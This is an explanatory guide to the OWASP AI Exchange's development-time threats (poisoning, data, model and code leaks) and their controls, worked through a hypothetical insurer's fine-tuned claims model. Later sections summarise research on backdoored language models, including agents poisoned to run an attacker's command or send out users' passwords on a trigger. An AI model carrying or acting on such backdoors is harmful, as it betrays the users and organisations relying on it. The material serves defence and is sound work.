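# Development-time threats in the OWASP AI Exchange: poisoning, data leaks and model theft during AI engineering

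## Deciding which development-time threats apply

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its AI Exchange is a guide to attacks on AI systems and the countermeasures against them, which it calls controls. Rob van der Veer, Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, founded it in 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide. It took its current name a year later, and OWASP made it a flagship project in March 2025. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, the guide has over 300 pages and more than 170 authors, and anyone may reuse it without permission or credit.

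The OWASP AI Exchange changes constantly, so two people who cite it a few months apart may be using different lists. The account below follows the text as of early December 2026. A team that uses the guide should also note the date, or keep one of the PDF snapshots that OWASP offers.

OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* limits the guide to attacks on AI systems, which excludes harm that people do with AI. The guide also deals only with assets specific to AI, such as training data and model parameters (the numbers that training produces). The organisation's existing security programme has to cover other assets, such as an ordinary customer database.

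### Sorting threats by where the attack happens

The AI Exchange divides threats into three groups by where the attack takes place, regardless of its effect. Development-time threats are attacks on the engineering environment, where a team prepares data and trains models, or on the suppliers of the data and models. Input threats come from people who only use the running system, by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Runtime conventional security threats are break-ins to the running system.

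Model theft therefore appears three times. A thief can copy the parameters from the engineering environment, for instance from a data scientist's version-control system. A thief can also break into the live system and read the parameters from disk or memory, or work out details from response times and power consumption. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* lists both under direct runtime model leak. Finally, a thief can send the model many queries and train a new model on the answers, without breaking in. OWASP's *2. Input threats* lists this as model exfiltration.

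The owner loses much the same thing each time, but the defences have little in common. A paying customer can harvest answers however tight the access rights on a storage bucket are, and a limit on queries does not stop an employee who has access to the repository. OWASP gave this reason for the arrangement in a version from about the end of 2023, explaining that it wanted to link threats to controls and that the controls differ with the attack surface.

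The arrangement is less convenient for readers who start from a harm, such as a competitor getting their model, because they have to look in three places. For them, the overview includes a matrix sorted by asset and harm. The matrix is a good index, but it is not a complete checklist because it has no separate row for leaks of source code and configuration, one of the six development-time threats.

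### The six threats

Development-time threats have two branches, poisoning and leaks. Poisoning means manipulating something so that the model behaves differently, and a leak means someone gets unauthorised access to something confidential. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* describes the three threats in each branch as follows.

| Threat | Asset | Attacker's route | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Changing data in storage, in transit or at the supplier; feeding false data in through the running system | Wrong outputs, either on ordinary inputs or only on inputs with a trigger |
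| Direct model poisoning | Parameters, training code, configuration, libraries | Tampering inside the engineering environment; swapping the model; hiding code in a model file | Wrong outputs; malicious code that runs when someone loads the model |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | A model from a supplier | Manipulating the model at the source or on its way to the customer | Unwanted behaviour that can persist through fine-tuning |
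| Training and test data leak | Training and test data | Theft or accidental exposure from the engineering environment or a supplier | Disclosure of personal data or company secrets |
| Model leak | Parameters and architecture | Insider access, a compromised repository, weak storage | Loss of intellectual property; a private copy on which to rehearse attacks |
| Source code and configuration leak | Code and settings that prepare the data and train the model | Access to the engineering environment | Loss of the know-how behind the model |

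Data poisoning and direct model poisoning can produce the same misbehaviour, but they target different assets, which determines what the defender has to protect. Supply-chain model poisoning can involve either technique. It is distinguished by its timing, because the manipulation happens before the model arrives, when the recipient cannot protect the parameters.

The routes to the data deserve attention because several of them lie outside the organisation. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* similarly distinguishes poisoning before, during and after the data enters an organisation's systems. An attacker who has a route may aim to sabotage the model or to plant a backdoor in it. In OWASP's example of sabotage, a missile's camera system learns from a database to which an attacker has added pictures of houses labelled "fighter plane". A good test set may expose this, since houses are ordinary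 inputs. To create a backdoor, the attacker uses only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors. Normal tests will probably miss this, and the attacker can later paint crosses on real doors to trigger the error.

Older audit files will use different names for some threats and controls. The May 2024 version of OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* called supply-chain model poisoning a "transfer learning attack", a term that now covers only cases where the recipient trains the supplied model further. Its entry on model leaks covered only parameters and listed loss of intellectual property as the only harm. OWASP later added that attackers can rehearse attacks on a stolen copy, which makes the threat relevant to models that nobody would consider trade secrets. The 2024 version also had a separate control for development data, #DEVDATAPROTECT, whose content is now part of #DEV SECURITY.

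### What is different about AI engineering

OWASP lists seven "particularities" of AI engineering that explain why even a well-run software department has to consider development-time threats. The one with the widest consequences is the use of real data. Ordinary developers can test with invented customers while the real records stay in production under the strictest protection, but a model has to learn from the real records. The company's most sensitive data therefore ends up in the engineering environment, where people experiment, install packages and make copies, and it has to be protected there too.

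Data, code, configuration and parameters all shape the model's behaviour, so an attacker who can write to them can poison the model. Code, configuration and parameters are also typically critical intellectual property, so an attacker who can only read them can still steal something valuable. A data scientist's project folder therefore needs protection against both tampering and theft, but most companies protect folders of experiments less than this.

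The other four involve outsiders. An AI project takes in things that a conventional software project does not: data, models, AI components, model hosting, and "abilities", meaning the tools and instructions that third parties supply to AI agents. External software runs inside the engineering environment, for example to train the model, and could reach the training data there. Some software, such as data-processing libraries or the training framework itself, never runs in production. OWASP counts these last two as separate particularities, but they overlap so much that a team can treat them as one. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* independently supports the point. It names the framework PyTorch and the package manager Conda as typical parts of a training set-up, and warns that poor dependency management, unsecured storage or weak configuration can expose models.

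The last particularity is that development can involve several organisations. They may train a model together without pooling their data (federated learning), merge small add-on modules that each has fine-tuned, or send a model to an outside service to be converted to another format. Spreading the data in this way can lower the risk that all of it leaks at once, but it also creates more places where someone can poison the model.

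In May 2024, the list included only the points about real data, poisoning and intellectual property. Much of the material on suppliers and development tools was already in the text under the supply chain control, including a warning that data scientists install packages in their notebooks, which the usual scans don't cover. Moving it to the top of the page is still useful because people read the introduction when they decide what is in scope.

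### From six threats to a scope

OWASP recommends choosing among the threats through threat modelling, which means working out which attacks could apply in theory, how they could realistically happen, and what damage they would do. To prepare, the team makes an inventory by drawing the flow of data, instructions and actions through the system, listing the artefacts at each step (datasets, models, prompts, tools), and naming an owner or supplier for each. Four questions then cover the development-time category. The first three adapt OWASP's own, and the fourth follows from its description of the code leak.

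1. Who trains or fine-tunes the model? If a supplier does, consider supply-chain model poisoning. If the team does, consider data poisoning, including poisoned data from third parties, and direct model poisoning. A team that fine-tunes somebody else's model has to answer "both" and takes on all three. OWASP sets out the answers as alternatives, which makes this easy to overlook.
2. Is the training or test data sensitive? If so, consider a data leak.
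3. Is the model intellectual property, or would a copy help someone attack the running system? If either holds, consider a model leak, unless the model is already public, in which case nobody needs to steal it. The overview mentions only evasion here (inputs crafted to cause a wrong decision). The threat's own description extends to any input attack, and the wider test is the safer one, since a thief can rehearse prompt injection on a private copy just as well.
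4. Would the code and settings reveal something valuable about how the team made the model? If so, consider a source code and configuration leak.

The answers depend heavily on where the model comes from. OWASP distinguishes three delivery models: using a hosted model that the supplier operates, running a model obtained from elsewhere, and training or adapting one. The six threats apply to these roughly as follows.

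| Threat | Hosted model, unchanged | Downloaded model, unchanged | Trained or fine-tuned in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Supplier must prevent it | Supplier must prevent it | Applies |
| Direct model poisoning | Supplier must prevent it | Applies after the download | Applies |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | Applies | Applies | Applies if the team starts from a supplied model |
| Training and test data leak | Applies to sensitive test data | Applies to sensitive test data | Applies if the data is sensitive |
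| Model leak | Supplier must prevent it | Does not apply if the model is public | Applies if the model is valuable or open to input attacks |
| Source code and configuration leak | Supplier must prevent it | Supplier must prevent it | Applies if the code is valuable |

Two of these entries cover more than OWASP's questions do. The questions include direct model poisoning only for teams that train models, but the threat also includes replacing a stored model with a different one, which can happen to a downloaded file before deployment. The question about data leaks mentions only training data. Customer records can also leak when a team uses them to test a hosted model, even if the team has trained nothing.

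Fine-tuning a hosted model doesn't fit any one column, because the customer has to send its training data to the provider's cloud and the two share the responsibilities. A single product can also mix all three arrangements, so OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component rather than for the product as a whole.

The customer still has to consider threats that fall under "Supplier must prevent it". If a poisoned hosted model approves fraudulent payments, the customer loses the money. OWASP advises agreeing on who handles what, for instance in a responsibility matrix, and then obtaining assurance that the supplier does its part. It concedes that providers are typically not very open about their security. If a supplier stays vague, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection, or choose another supplier.

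A threat that applies in theory may still not be worth spending money on. The team has to ask who would gain from the attack and how much, what access that person has, and what damage the attack would do. OWASP notes that many teams protect themselves against attacks that don't matter to them, such as the reconstruction of non-sensitive training data. By the same reasoning, training data needs strong protection if poisoning it would substantially benefit a group of attackers.

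### Cases on the border

Some assets don't belong clearly to either development or operation. The clearest example is a model that keeps learning from data collected while the system runs. Someone could open fake accounts and post positive reviews so that a shop's model recommends a product more often. OWASP counts this as data poisoning, even though the attacker never accesses the engineering environment. It also treats the live system as a possible source of training data leaks. A team that retrains on live data should therefore include the point of collection in its scope.

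Augmentation data is harder to place. The system retrieves this data while it runs and adds it to the model's input, as when a chatbot looks up company documents before it answers. The development-time page includes such data in its definition of data poisoning, while the runtime page lists what is in practice the same attack as a separate threat, augmentation data manipulation. It seems best to record the attack once, as a runtime threat, and to follow OWASP's advice to protect the document store as training data would be protected. Otherwise, a company with a hosted model could conclude from the table above that poisoning is only its supplier's responsibility, and leave its document store open to many of its staff.

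System prompts are the standing instructions that a system adds to each input. Engineers keep one copy in a repository, and the live system holds another. OWASP treats system prompts as augmentation data in operation and also as something to protect during agent development. Both copies affect what the model does, so both belong on the inventory.

The May 2024 text on development-time threats did not cover agents, which are systems in which a model's output triggers actions without a person approving each one. By December 2026 it had four entries on them, but these add little to the tree. Malicious agent training follows the existing poisoning routes, as OWASP points out. Manipulation of agent behaviour means tampering with prompts, reward functions, human feedback data or configuration, and most of that is data poisoning or direct model poisoning under another name. Planning system poisoning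 targets the templates and rules an agent uses to make its plans, which count as augmentation data if the running agent stores them. The fourth entry, vulnerabilities in tool integration, covers weaknesses that an attacker might use, such as passwords written into a connector's code, rather than an attack. A team can deal with these when it checks its suppliers. A team that builds no agents can ignore all four entries.

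### An insurer's fine-tuned model

A hypothetical insurer wants a model to read incoming claims and recommend either payment or a fraud investigation. It downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and fine-tunes it on rented cloud servers using 200,000 past claim records. A contractor has labelled each record as honest or suspicious. The insurer keeps the fine-tuned model to itself.

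Data poisoning applies, and a fraud ring would have an obvious motive for it. If the ring could teach the model to approve any claim that names a certain repair shop, it would earn money until someone noticed. It might bribe someone at the contractor or break into the cloud storage. It might also have planted the text without a break-in by filing claims in earlier years, because claimants wrote much of the text in those 200,000 records, though it would also need those claims to be labelled in its favour.

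Supply-chain model poisoning applies because the insurer did not train the base model, and the threat's older name, transfer learning attack, fits this case exactly. The likelihood is lower because anyone who tampered with a general-purpose model is unlikely to have been targeting this insurer. But the insurer probably has no contract with the developer and therefore no one to question, so it has to judge the source and test the model on its own. Direct model poisoning also applies, since the fine-tuning code, its settings and the finished parameters are all in a rented environment where outside software runs.

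A leak of the claim records would matter most. They hold names, injuries and bank details, and copies exist at the insurer, the contractor and in the cloud. Any records set aside for testing are just as sensitive.

The threat of a model leak applies to the fine-tuned model but not to the base model, which is already public. A fraudster with a copy of the fine-tuned model could reword a claim repeatedly until it passed, with no query limit or monitoring. OWASP also notes that a stolen model can disclose training data, so a leak could also expose claim records. Secrecy protects the insurer somewhat less than it would protect a company with a wholly private model, because an attacker can already practise on the public base.

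The remaining threat is a leak of source code or configuration. If the insurer follows a standard fine-tuning recipe, the code has little value to a competitor, and the usual repository protections are enough. Labelling instructions stored with the code would be an exception, because a reader could learn from them what the insurer finds suspicious. The insurer should move any such instructions in with the claim records, and can then accept the remaining risk. The other five threats need controls, and for each the insurer depends partly on the contractor, the cloud provider or the developer of the base model.

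## Securing the engineering environment and its suppliers

The insurer's five remaining threats share most of their defences because they concern the same stores and servers, where people prepare data and train models, and the same suppliers. OWASP offers five controls for these. It generally advises starting with the highest risks and the cheapest controls. That puts #DEV SECURITY first, since it mostly extends protections an organisation already has, and #SEGREGATE DATA next. #CONF COMPUTE and #FEDERATED LEARNING need special technology and suit fewer projects. #SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE has to start before the first download and continue alongside the other controls.

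### Extending ordinary security to AI assets

#DEV SECURITY means adding training data, test data, model parameters and technical documentation to the assets that the security programme already protects. OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* has a longer list, which includes validation data, records of experiments and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training). The usual measures then apply. The team encrypts the assets in storage, gives each person only the access that their work requires, screens staff and scans engineers' machines for malware.

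The team also logs access. OWASP suggests watching for suspicious changes to data, for instance those made outside office hours. Catching leaks requires logging reads as well, because copying a file does not change it.

Integrity checks are meant to catch tampering. When engineers build the system, they verify signatures or checksums on the source code and audit the outside libraries. After training, they record a hash of the approved parameters, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Before deployment and at every update, they compare the current file's hash with the recorded one. The check also has to cover the configuration files, the code that runs the model and the tokenizer (which splits text into units), since a change to any of these can alter the model's behaviour. At deployment, automated scripts reduce human error and let the team return to an earlier version,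 and continued monitoring picks up unauthorised changes.

Datasets need hashes too, especially those that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, stores the web addresses of images, and whoever controls an address can change the image after the dataset's makers have collected the link. Checking each image against a stored hash reveals the change.

A hash only shows that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. If a fraud ring corrupted the insurer's claims before that moment, every later check will pass. An attacker who can write to both the file and the list of hashes can replace both, so the list belongs where the training accounts cannot change it. A quick test of the hash check is to alter one byte in a copy of the parameters and see whether the deployment script rejects it. Encrypting stored files, likewise, does not protect them from an employee who logs in normally.

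Securing the AI engineering environment adds only a modest cost where a good security programme exists, but such programmes often cover that environment poorly. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that standard application security tools can miss vulnerable packages and exposed passwords there. It also suggests honeypots, which are fake assets that expose an intruder who touches them. One example is a server that looks like a development machine and has a name like "lab".

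### Separating the zones

Least privilege is hard to enforce when everything is in one cloud account. #SEGREGATE DATA means keeping sensitive development data in separate areas, each with its own access rights. OWASP's examples are areas for external data, application development, data engineering and training, plus the operational environment if the live system collects training data. An application engineer may need to read training records but never change them, and separate areas let the team grant read access without write access.

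The separate training area protects most against poisoning. Data arrives there after other people have collected, labelled and cleaned it, so checking it on entry may catch tampering at a supplier or during preparation. The team has to run this check inside the protected area. If data engineers can still write to the files afterwards, so can anyone who steals an engineer's password, and the data used for training may have been altered since the check. The checking tools need the same protection, because an attacker who can edit them can switch them off.

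RAND also recommends isolating training environments, partly because isolation limits the damage when a component is compromised. Isolation helps with leaks only if the team also blocks outgoing connections that training doesn't need. Otherwise a malicious package can read the records and send them out.

An engineer who cannot open the raw claims takes longer to find out why the model misjudges some of them, and may keep private copies to get around the restriction. The control is most likely to fail through these copies, so an auditor should log in under each role, try to read, change and export data, and then search laptops and shared folders for copies.

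### Hiding data while it is in use

Someone with legitimate access to the training area can still read what is in it. #CONF COMPUTE (confidential computing) hides training data and parameters from model engineers, even during training. OWASP describes it in a single sentence and recommends it only "if available and possible". It is commonly done with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory other software on the machine cannot read. This protects the data even while a program is using it, which ordinary file encryption does not do.

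Confidential computing appeals to the insurer because the insurer rents its servers. Depending on the design, it can keep out the cloud provider's administrators as well as the insurer's own engineers. But it needs suitable hardware and makes debugging harder still, because nobody can look up a claim that the model got wrong unless the design allows exceptions.

It also does nothing about code that runs inside the protected area, so a malicious training library there can read the claims. OWASP also lists the control against poisoning, which makes sense up to a point, since people who cannot reach the data there cannot alter it. But the control does not stop records that were poisoned at an earlier stage.

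### Training without pooling the data

#FEDERATED LEARNING is an option when several organisations or devices each hold part of the data. Suppose the insurer and four competitors wanted a joint model of fraud. Training would take four steps, usually repeated many times:

1. A central server sends the current model to each company.
2. Each company trains that model on its own claims.
3. Each company returns its updated model.
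4. The server combines the updates into a new model.

The claims never leave the companies. This lowers the risk that all of them leak at once but raises the risk that some do. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five companies has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all five companies leak in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. A central store with the same 2% chance of a leak would expose all the claims at once. Real leaks are not fully independent, since all five companies might run the same vulnerable training software.

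Poisoning becomes easier because any of the five, or anyone who breaks into one of them, can send the server a harmful update. The others cannot inspect the claims behind it. The model also travels back and forth, which gives thieves more places to copy it.

OWASP explains that a dishonest server operator can manipulate the shared parameters and reconstruct a participant's data from how those parameters change. Participants therefore still need to minimise their data and add noise to what they send. They also lose the ability to run ordinary queries over the combined data, and have to handle differences in equipment. The insurer in the example already holds its own records in one place, so it has no reason to adopt this approach.

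### Checking what comes from outside

#SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE covers data, models, hosting, software and agents' tools that the team gets from others. OWASP counts other departments of the same organisation as suppliers, which is sensible, because a colleague's dataset can be as poorly documented as a stranger's.

The team starts by recording the origin, version, licence, hash, owner and dependencies of each dataset and model, along with any fine-tuning. This provenance record is often called an AI bill of materials. OWASP's format for it, CycloneDX, has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. To be useful, the record has to include who made each claim, what it covers and the evidence for it, and the team has to update the record when the system changes. OWASP points out that the record blocks nothing by itself, so the insurer would also need something like a deployment script that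 rejects any model whose hash is missing from it.

These records also help attackers, because they list a system's components. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), published by the security training organisation SANS Institute, advises limiting who can see them. The guidelines follow the AI Exchange closely and share an author with it, Rob van der Veer, so agreement between the two is not independent support.

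The team should check a downloaded model before loading it, because loading can run code. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, allows a file to carry commands that run when it is loaded. According to OWASP, public model repositories have repeatedly carried models with malicious code in such formats. The team should verify the file's hash, scan it for commands that start programs or open other files, and list the model's layers without loading it to look for unusual ones. When possible, it should use a format that holds only numbers and descriptions of them, such as safetensors.

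The team can then run the model in an isolated environment, feed it ordinary and random inputs, and watch for unexpected system calls or network traffic. This can expose malicious code, but it will probably miss a backdoor in the parameters. Abugharbia and colleagues consider such backdoors difficult or even impossible to remove by fine-tuning. They recommend attacking every imported model by hand to see how it misbehaves, and keeping approved models in an internal library for developers to use.

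An organisation also needs to review its suppliers. OWASP's list of things to check includes a supplier's reputation, testing practices, access controls, willingness to undergo audits, and how it reports vulnerabilities and incidents. Customers of a hosted model should also ask about silent updates, which may change the model's behaviour. The insurer can ask its labelling contractor such questions and write the answers into the contract. It can do the same with a cloud provider if it has enough bargaining power.

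All this depends on honest and complete records. A supplier may not know that someone has compromised its systems, or where its own suppliers got their data. OWASP accepts that trust in long supply chains remains a matter of probability.

### Signing models

A hash shows that a file matches a reference, but not who supplied the reference. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace the model and the published hash together. To guard against this, the supplier can digitally sign the model with a private key, and the recipient can check the signature with a public key obtained through a trusted channel.

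Models are awkward to sign because they consist of many files in different formats. If a signature covers the parameters but not the configuration or the tokenizer, an attacker can alter the unsigned files without invalidating the signature.

OWASP states that no standard exists yet for signing models, and refers to a group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that is working on a specification. The group may have made progress since that was written. A team should check what OpenSSF currently offers before designing its own scheme, and an auditor should not accept the lack of a standard as a reason for leaving models unsigned.

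Even a perfect signing scheme proves only where a model came from and that it has not changed since it was signed. If someone poisoned the model before the supplier signed it, the signature will still be valid.

### Which controls OWASP lists for which threat

Each threat in the AI Exchange has its own list of controls. The table shows which of the five shared controls appear in each list.

| Threat | #DEV SECURITY | #SEGREGATE DATA | #CONF COMPUTE | #FEDERATED LEARNING | #SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE |
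|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training and test data leak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model leak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Source code and configuration leak | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The row for supply-chain model poisoning is nearly empty because OWASP leaves the other development-time protections to the supplier. The customer should ask the supplier for them.

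None of the six lists includes federated learning, although the introduction to the category names it among the controls. The overview table in an older snapshot of the OWASP AI Exchange lists it for five of the six threats and omits the sixth, the code leak. A later snapshot hosted by the certification company EXIN does the same. The current lists are the better guide, because federated learning makes poisoning easier and helps against data leaks only where the data is already spread out. An auditor should not mark a project down for not using it.

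OWASP's list of controls for data leaks leaves out supplier management, which looks like an oversight because its definition of the threat includes theft through the supply chain. The contractor holds copies of the insurer's claims, and the insurer's internal security can't protect those copies. Teams should add supplier management themselves, both for data leaks and for code leaks if an outside firm writes or stores the training code.

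### Three leaks at the insurer

Suppose the insurer starts with a single cloud project. The insurer's eight data scientists share one storage area for claims, code and finished models, and the contractor's staff log in to the same area to label records. All of them can read all 200,000 claims, and so can any package a data scientist installs. The cloud provider's administrators may have access too.

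With separate zones, the contractor sees only the batch it is labelling, in an external area. Two data engineers prepare the records, and the training job reads the result through its own account. The application developers see no real claims. A stolen contractor password now exposes a few thousand records at most. The contractor could still save copies on its own machines, a risk that only the contract, audits and sharing less data can address.

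The insurer should therefore also reduce what the records contain. For data leaks, OWASP recommends limiting sensitive data in addition to applying the shared controls, and RAND recommends minimising and pseudonymising training data. Labellers don't need bank account numbers. The numbers might be useful for training, since several claimants sharing an account can be a sign of fraud, but replacing each number with a consistent code preserves that pattern. The insurer can keep the key to the codes outside the engineering environment.

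The same people had access to the fine-tuned parameters. After segregation, the training job writes the parameters to a store that only the deployment system can read, and application developers can send inputs to the model but cannot download it. A model engineer with access to the training zone can still copy the parameters unless the insurer also uses confidential computing or blocks exports. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base model unchanged and produce a small add-on file. Because the base model is public, a thief needs only that file, which is much easier to smuggle out than a complete model. The inventory should list the file separately.

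The training code benefits least from extra protection, so the insurer can leave it in an ordinary private repository. The insurer should check that the code contains no passwords for the claims store, because they would turn an otherwise harmless code leak into a data leak. The insurer moves the labelling instructions to the zone that holds the claims.

### Why a stolen model endangers the live system

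A thief with a copy of the model can rehearse attacks without query limits or monitoring, and can also use the model's parameters. With these, the thief can often calculate which small changes to an input would shift the model's decision most, which takes far fewer attempts than guessing. The thief then submits one claim, prepared on the copy, to the live system, where monitoring has no series of failed attempts to detect.

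The base model needs no protection from theft, since it is already public, but the insurer's copy still needs integrity checks.

In a transfer attack, someone develops an attack on a similar public model and then tries it on the real target. Abugharbia and colleagues advise planning for this whether or not an organisation shares its own model, so the insurer also needs defences on the live system.

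The sources give similar advice on guarding parameters and differ mainly in emphasis. RAND recommends isolating training environments, explicitly as a defence against model theft, and basing access rights on each person's role. It also recommends penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the environment. OWASP shares the core of this advice and adds confidential computing, which matters most to a team that doesn't fully trust its own engineers or its cloud provider. The insurer could sensibly set up the separate zones and roles first, then pay someone to try to steal the add-on file, and decide on confidential computing once it knows how far the tester got.

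## Preventing, detecting and removing poisoning

Access rights and hashes do not protect against records that were already false when they arrived. OWASP has separate controls for that problem. Most of them require access to the training data, so a team that builds a model has far more options than one that downloads it.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Ordinary tests can catch sabotage. If poisoned records taught the insurer's model to approve injury claims of every kind, its accuracy on test claims would fall. Repeating the test after each update, which OWASP calls #CONTINUOUS VALIDATION, also catches sabotage introduced later. An attacker could keep the drop in accuracy within the normal variation between training runs, but would then do less damage.

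If a backdoor's trigger is the name of one repair shop, a model gets the same score with or without the backdoor on a test set that never mentions the shop. Reading the model's parameters doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because they are only numbers.

Test data from the same source as the training data may also be poisoned, which can inflate the model's score. If the insurer's 200,000 records include 100 poisoned ones and it sets aside a tenth for testing, about ten poisoned records will be in the test set. They carry the label the fraud ring wanted, so the test counts approving them as correct. The insurer should test on claims that its own investigators have labelled.

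Poisoning a language model may not lower its scores on general capability tests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the web text they trained models on, so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general capability tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

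### Filtering the data before training

#DATA QUALITY CONTROL means checking data before the model learns from it. Checks for valid dates and amounts catch little, because a poisoned record can be perfectly well formed. OWASP therefore adds methods that look for signs of manipulation:

- Outlier tests flag records that differ from the rest, such as a claim with strange wording. They also flag honest but rare claims, and an attacker can avoid them by imitating ordinary ones.
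- Spectral signatures use the numbers that a trained model computes internally for each record. A shared trigger tends to shift these numbers in a common direction, so the method finds the direction in which the records vary most and scores each record by how far it lies along it. A weak trigger disappears in the ordinary variation.
- Activation clustering groups records by which of the model's neurons respond to them. Poisoned records may form a small group of their own, but only if there are enough of them.
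- Reject on Negative Impact trains the model with and without a record and rejects the record if it lowers performance. This suits sabotage. A backdoor record passes because it doesn't hurt performance on ordinary claims, and testing 200,000 records singly would take about as many training runs.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each record separately by how training on it would change the model, since a poisoned record tends to spread the change over more directions. It avoids clustering, which can fail when poison is very sparse or forms the majority. The method found every poisoned record in 16 tests on a model with 7 billion parameters. On one of the four datasets, however, it also flagged about 9% of the clean records, judging by the published scores. At that rate the insurer would have to review some 18,000 honest claims. The tests used data that was at least 1% poisoned,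 while only 0.05% of the insurer's records are poisoned.

### One hundred poisoned records

Checking a random sample by hand is a weak defence against so little poison. A 1% sample of the insurer's data contains 2,000 records, of which on average one is poisoned. The chance that none are poisoned is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Even if the sample includes a poisoned record, the reviewer still has to recognise it.

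Suppose a dataset of 200,000 records contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned records but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 90 poisoned records and 1,999 clean ones, and misses the other 10 poisoned records. Only about 4% of the flagged records are poisoned, because clean records far outnumber poisoned ones in the dataset.

OWASP therefore suggests separate thresholds for removal and for investigation. The insurer can delete the records that deviate most and have someone look at those that deviate moderately. Deleting all 2,089 would remove only 1% of the data, but that 1% may contain the unusual honest claims that are most important for training. Investigating all of them at five minutes each would take 174 hours. Investigation can also reveal the source of the poisoning. If many of the poisoned records came from one labeller, the insurer can remove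 all of that person's work, and perhaps catch the ten that the detector missed.

Real detectors vary widely in how much poison they catch. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter for paired images and text that caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. Three other filters caught between 7% and 47% of the poison on the same data. The insurer can't assume these rates would hold for its claims data, so it should plant 100 harmless test records in a copy of that data and count how many its filter finds. The draft EU standard, which the next section covers, also requires poisoning tests.

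A filter can miss some poisoned records and still prevent a backdoor. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, an older clustering method missed about a tenth of the poison on one dataset, yet models trained on the remaining data did not learn the backdoor. Whether a given number of missed records matters depends on how many it takes for a model to learn the backdoor.

### Outnumbering the poison

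#MORE TRAIN DATA means adding clean records, or slight variations of existing ones, until the model "forgets" the poisoned ones. OWASP recommends it only where the poisoned records are few. It also warns that the model may forget rare honest cases along with the poison, or fit the training data too closely.

The advice assumes that the share of poisoned data matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times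 as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic restricts the study's result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested is small by current standards, and the study did not check whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

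Later work partly addresses this. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to send out a user's passwords once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor took hold, but many more were needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also found a roughly constant threshold, but a much lower one. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data, though they did not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data.

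| Study | Training and model size | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning, 1 and 8 billion | Complying with harmful requests | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | Sending out passwords | None worked below 750; success was common from about 1,000 |
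| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion | Running an attacker's command | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts |

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training method, so 250 is not a universal figure. The insurer's 100 poisoned claims would be plenty by one row of the table and far too few by another. Approving claims from one shop is a simple behaviour, so the insurer should assume that 100 are enough. The ten that slip past its detector fall below every threshold in the table. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies the kind of small add-on file that the insurer might produce, measured an effect starting at 15 poisoned examples. But a fraud ring that expects a filter can plant ten times as many records.

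#MORE TRAIN DATA therefore offers little protection against backdoors in language models. If the insurer adds another 200,000 honest claims, the poisoned share halves, but all 100 poisoned records remain. Clean data can even help to hide a backdoor. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 working backdoors also went off on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, which makes them easier to notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, only 5 of 36 working backdoors did.

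These studies did not test sabotage, so extra data may still help against it. Correctly labelled claims from the ring's own repair shop would probably also help, because they contradict the pattern the model learns from the poisoned records, but the insurer doesn't know which shop that is.

### Changing how the model trains

#TRAIN DATA DISTORTION alters untrusted data so that the model cannot learn the trigger. Engineers can add noise to images or compress them. For text, they can drop a field. The insurer could replace every repair shop's name with the words "repair shop", which would remove this particular trigger but also a genuine sign of fraud.

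Distortion has to happen in the protected training area, since an attacker who can write to the data afterwards can put the trigger back. It also works poorly when the trigger is a concept rather than a specific string. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor using various names for Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then triggered it too.

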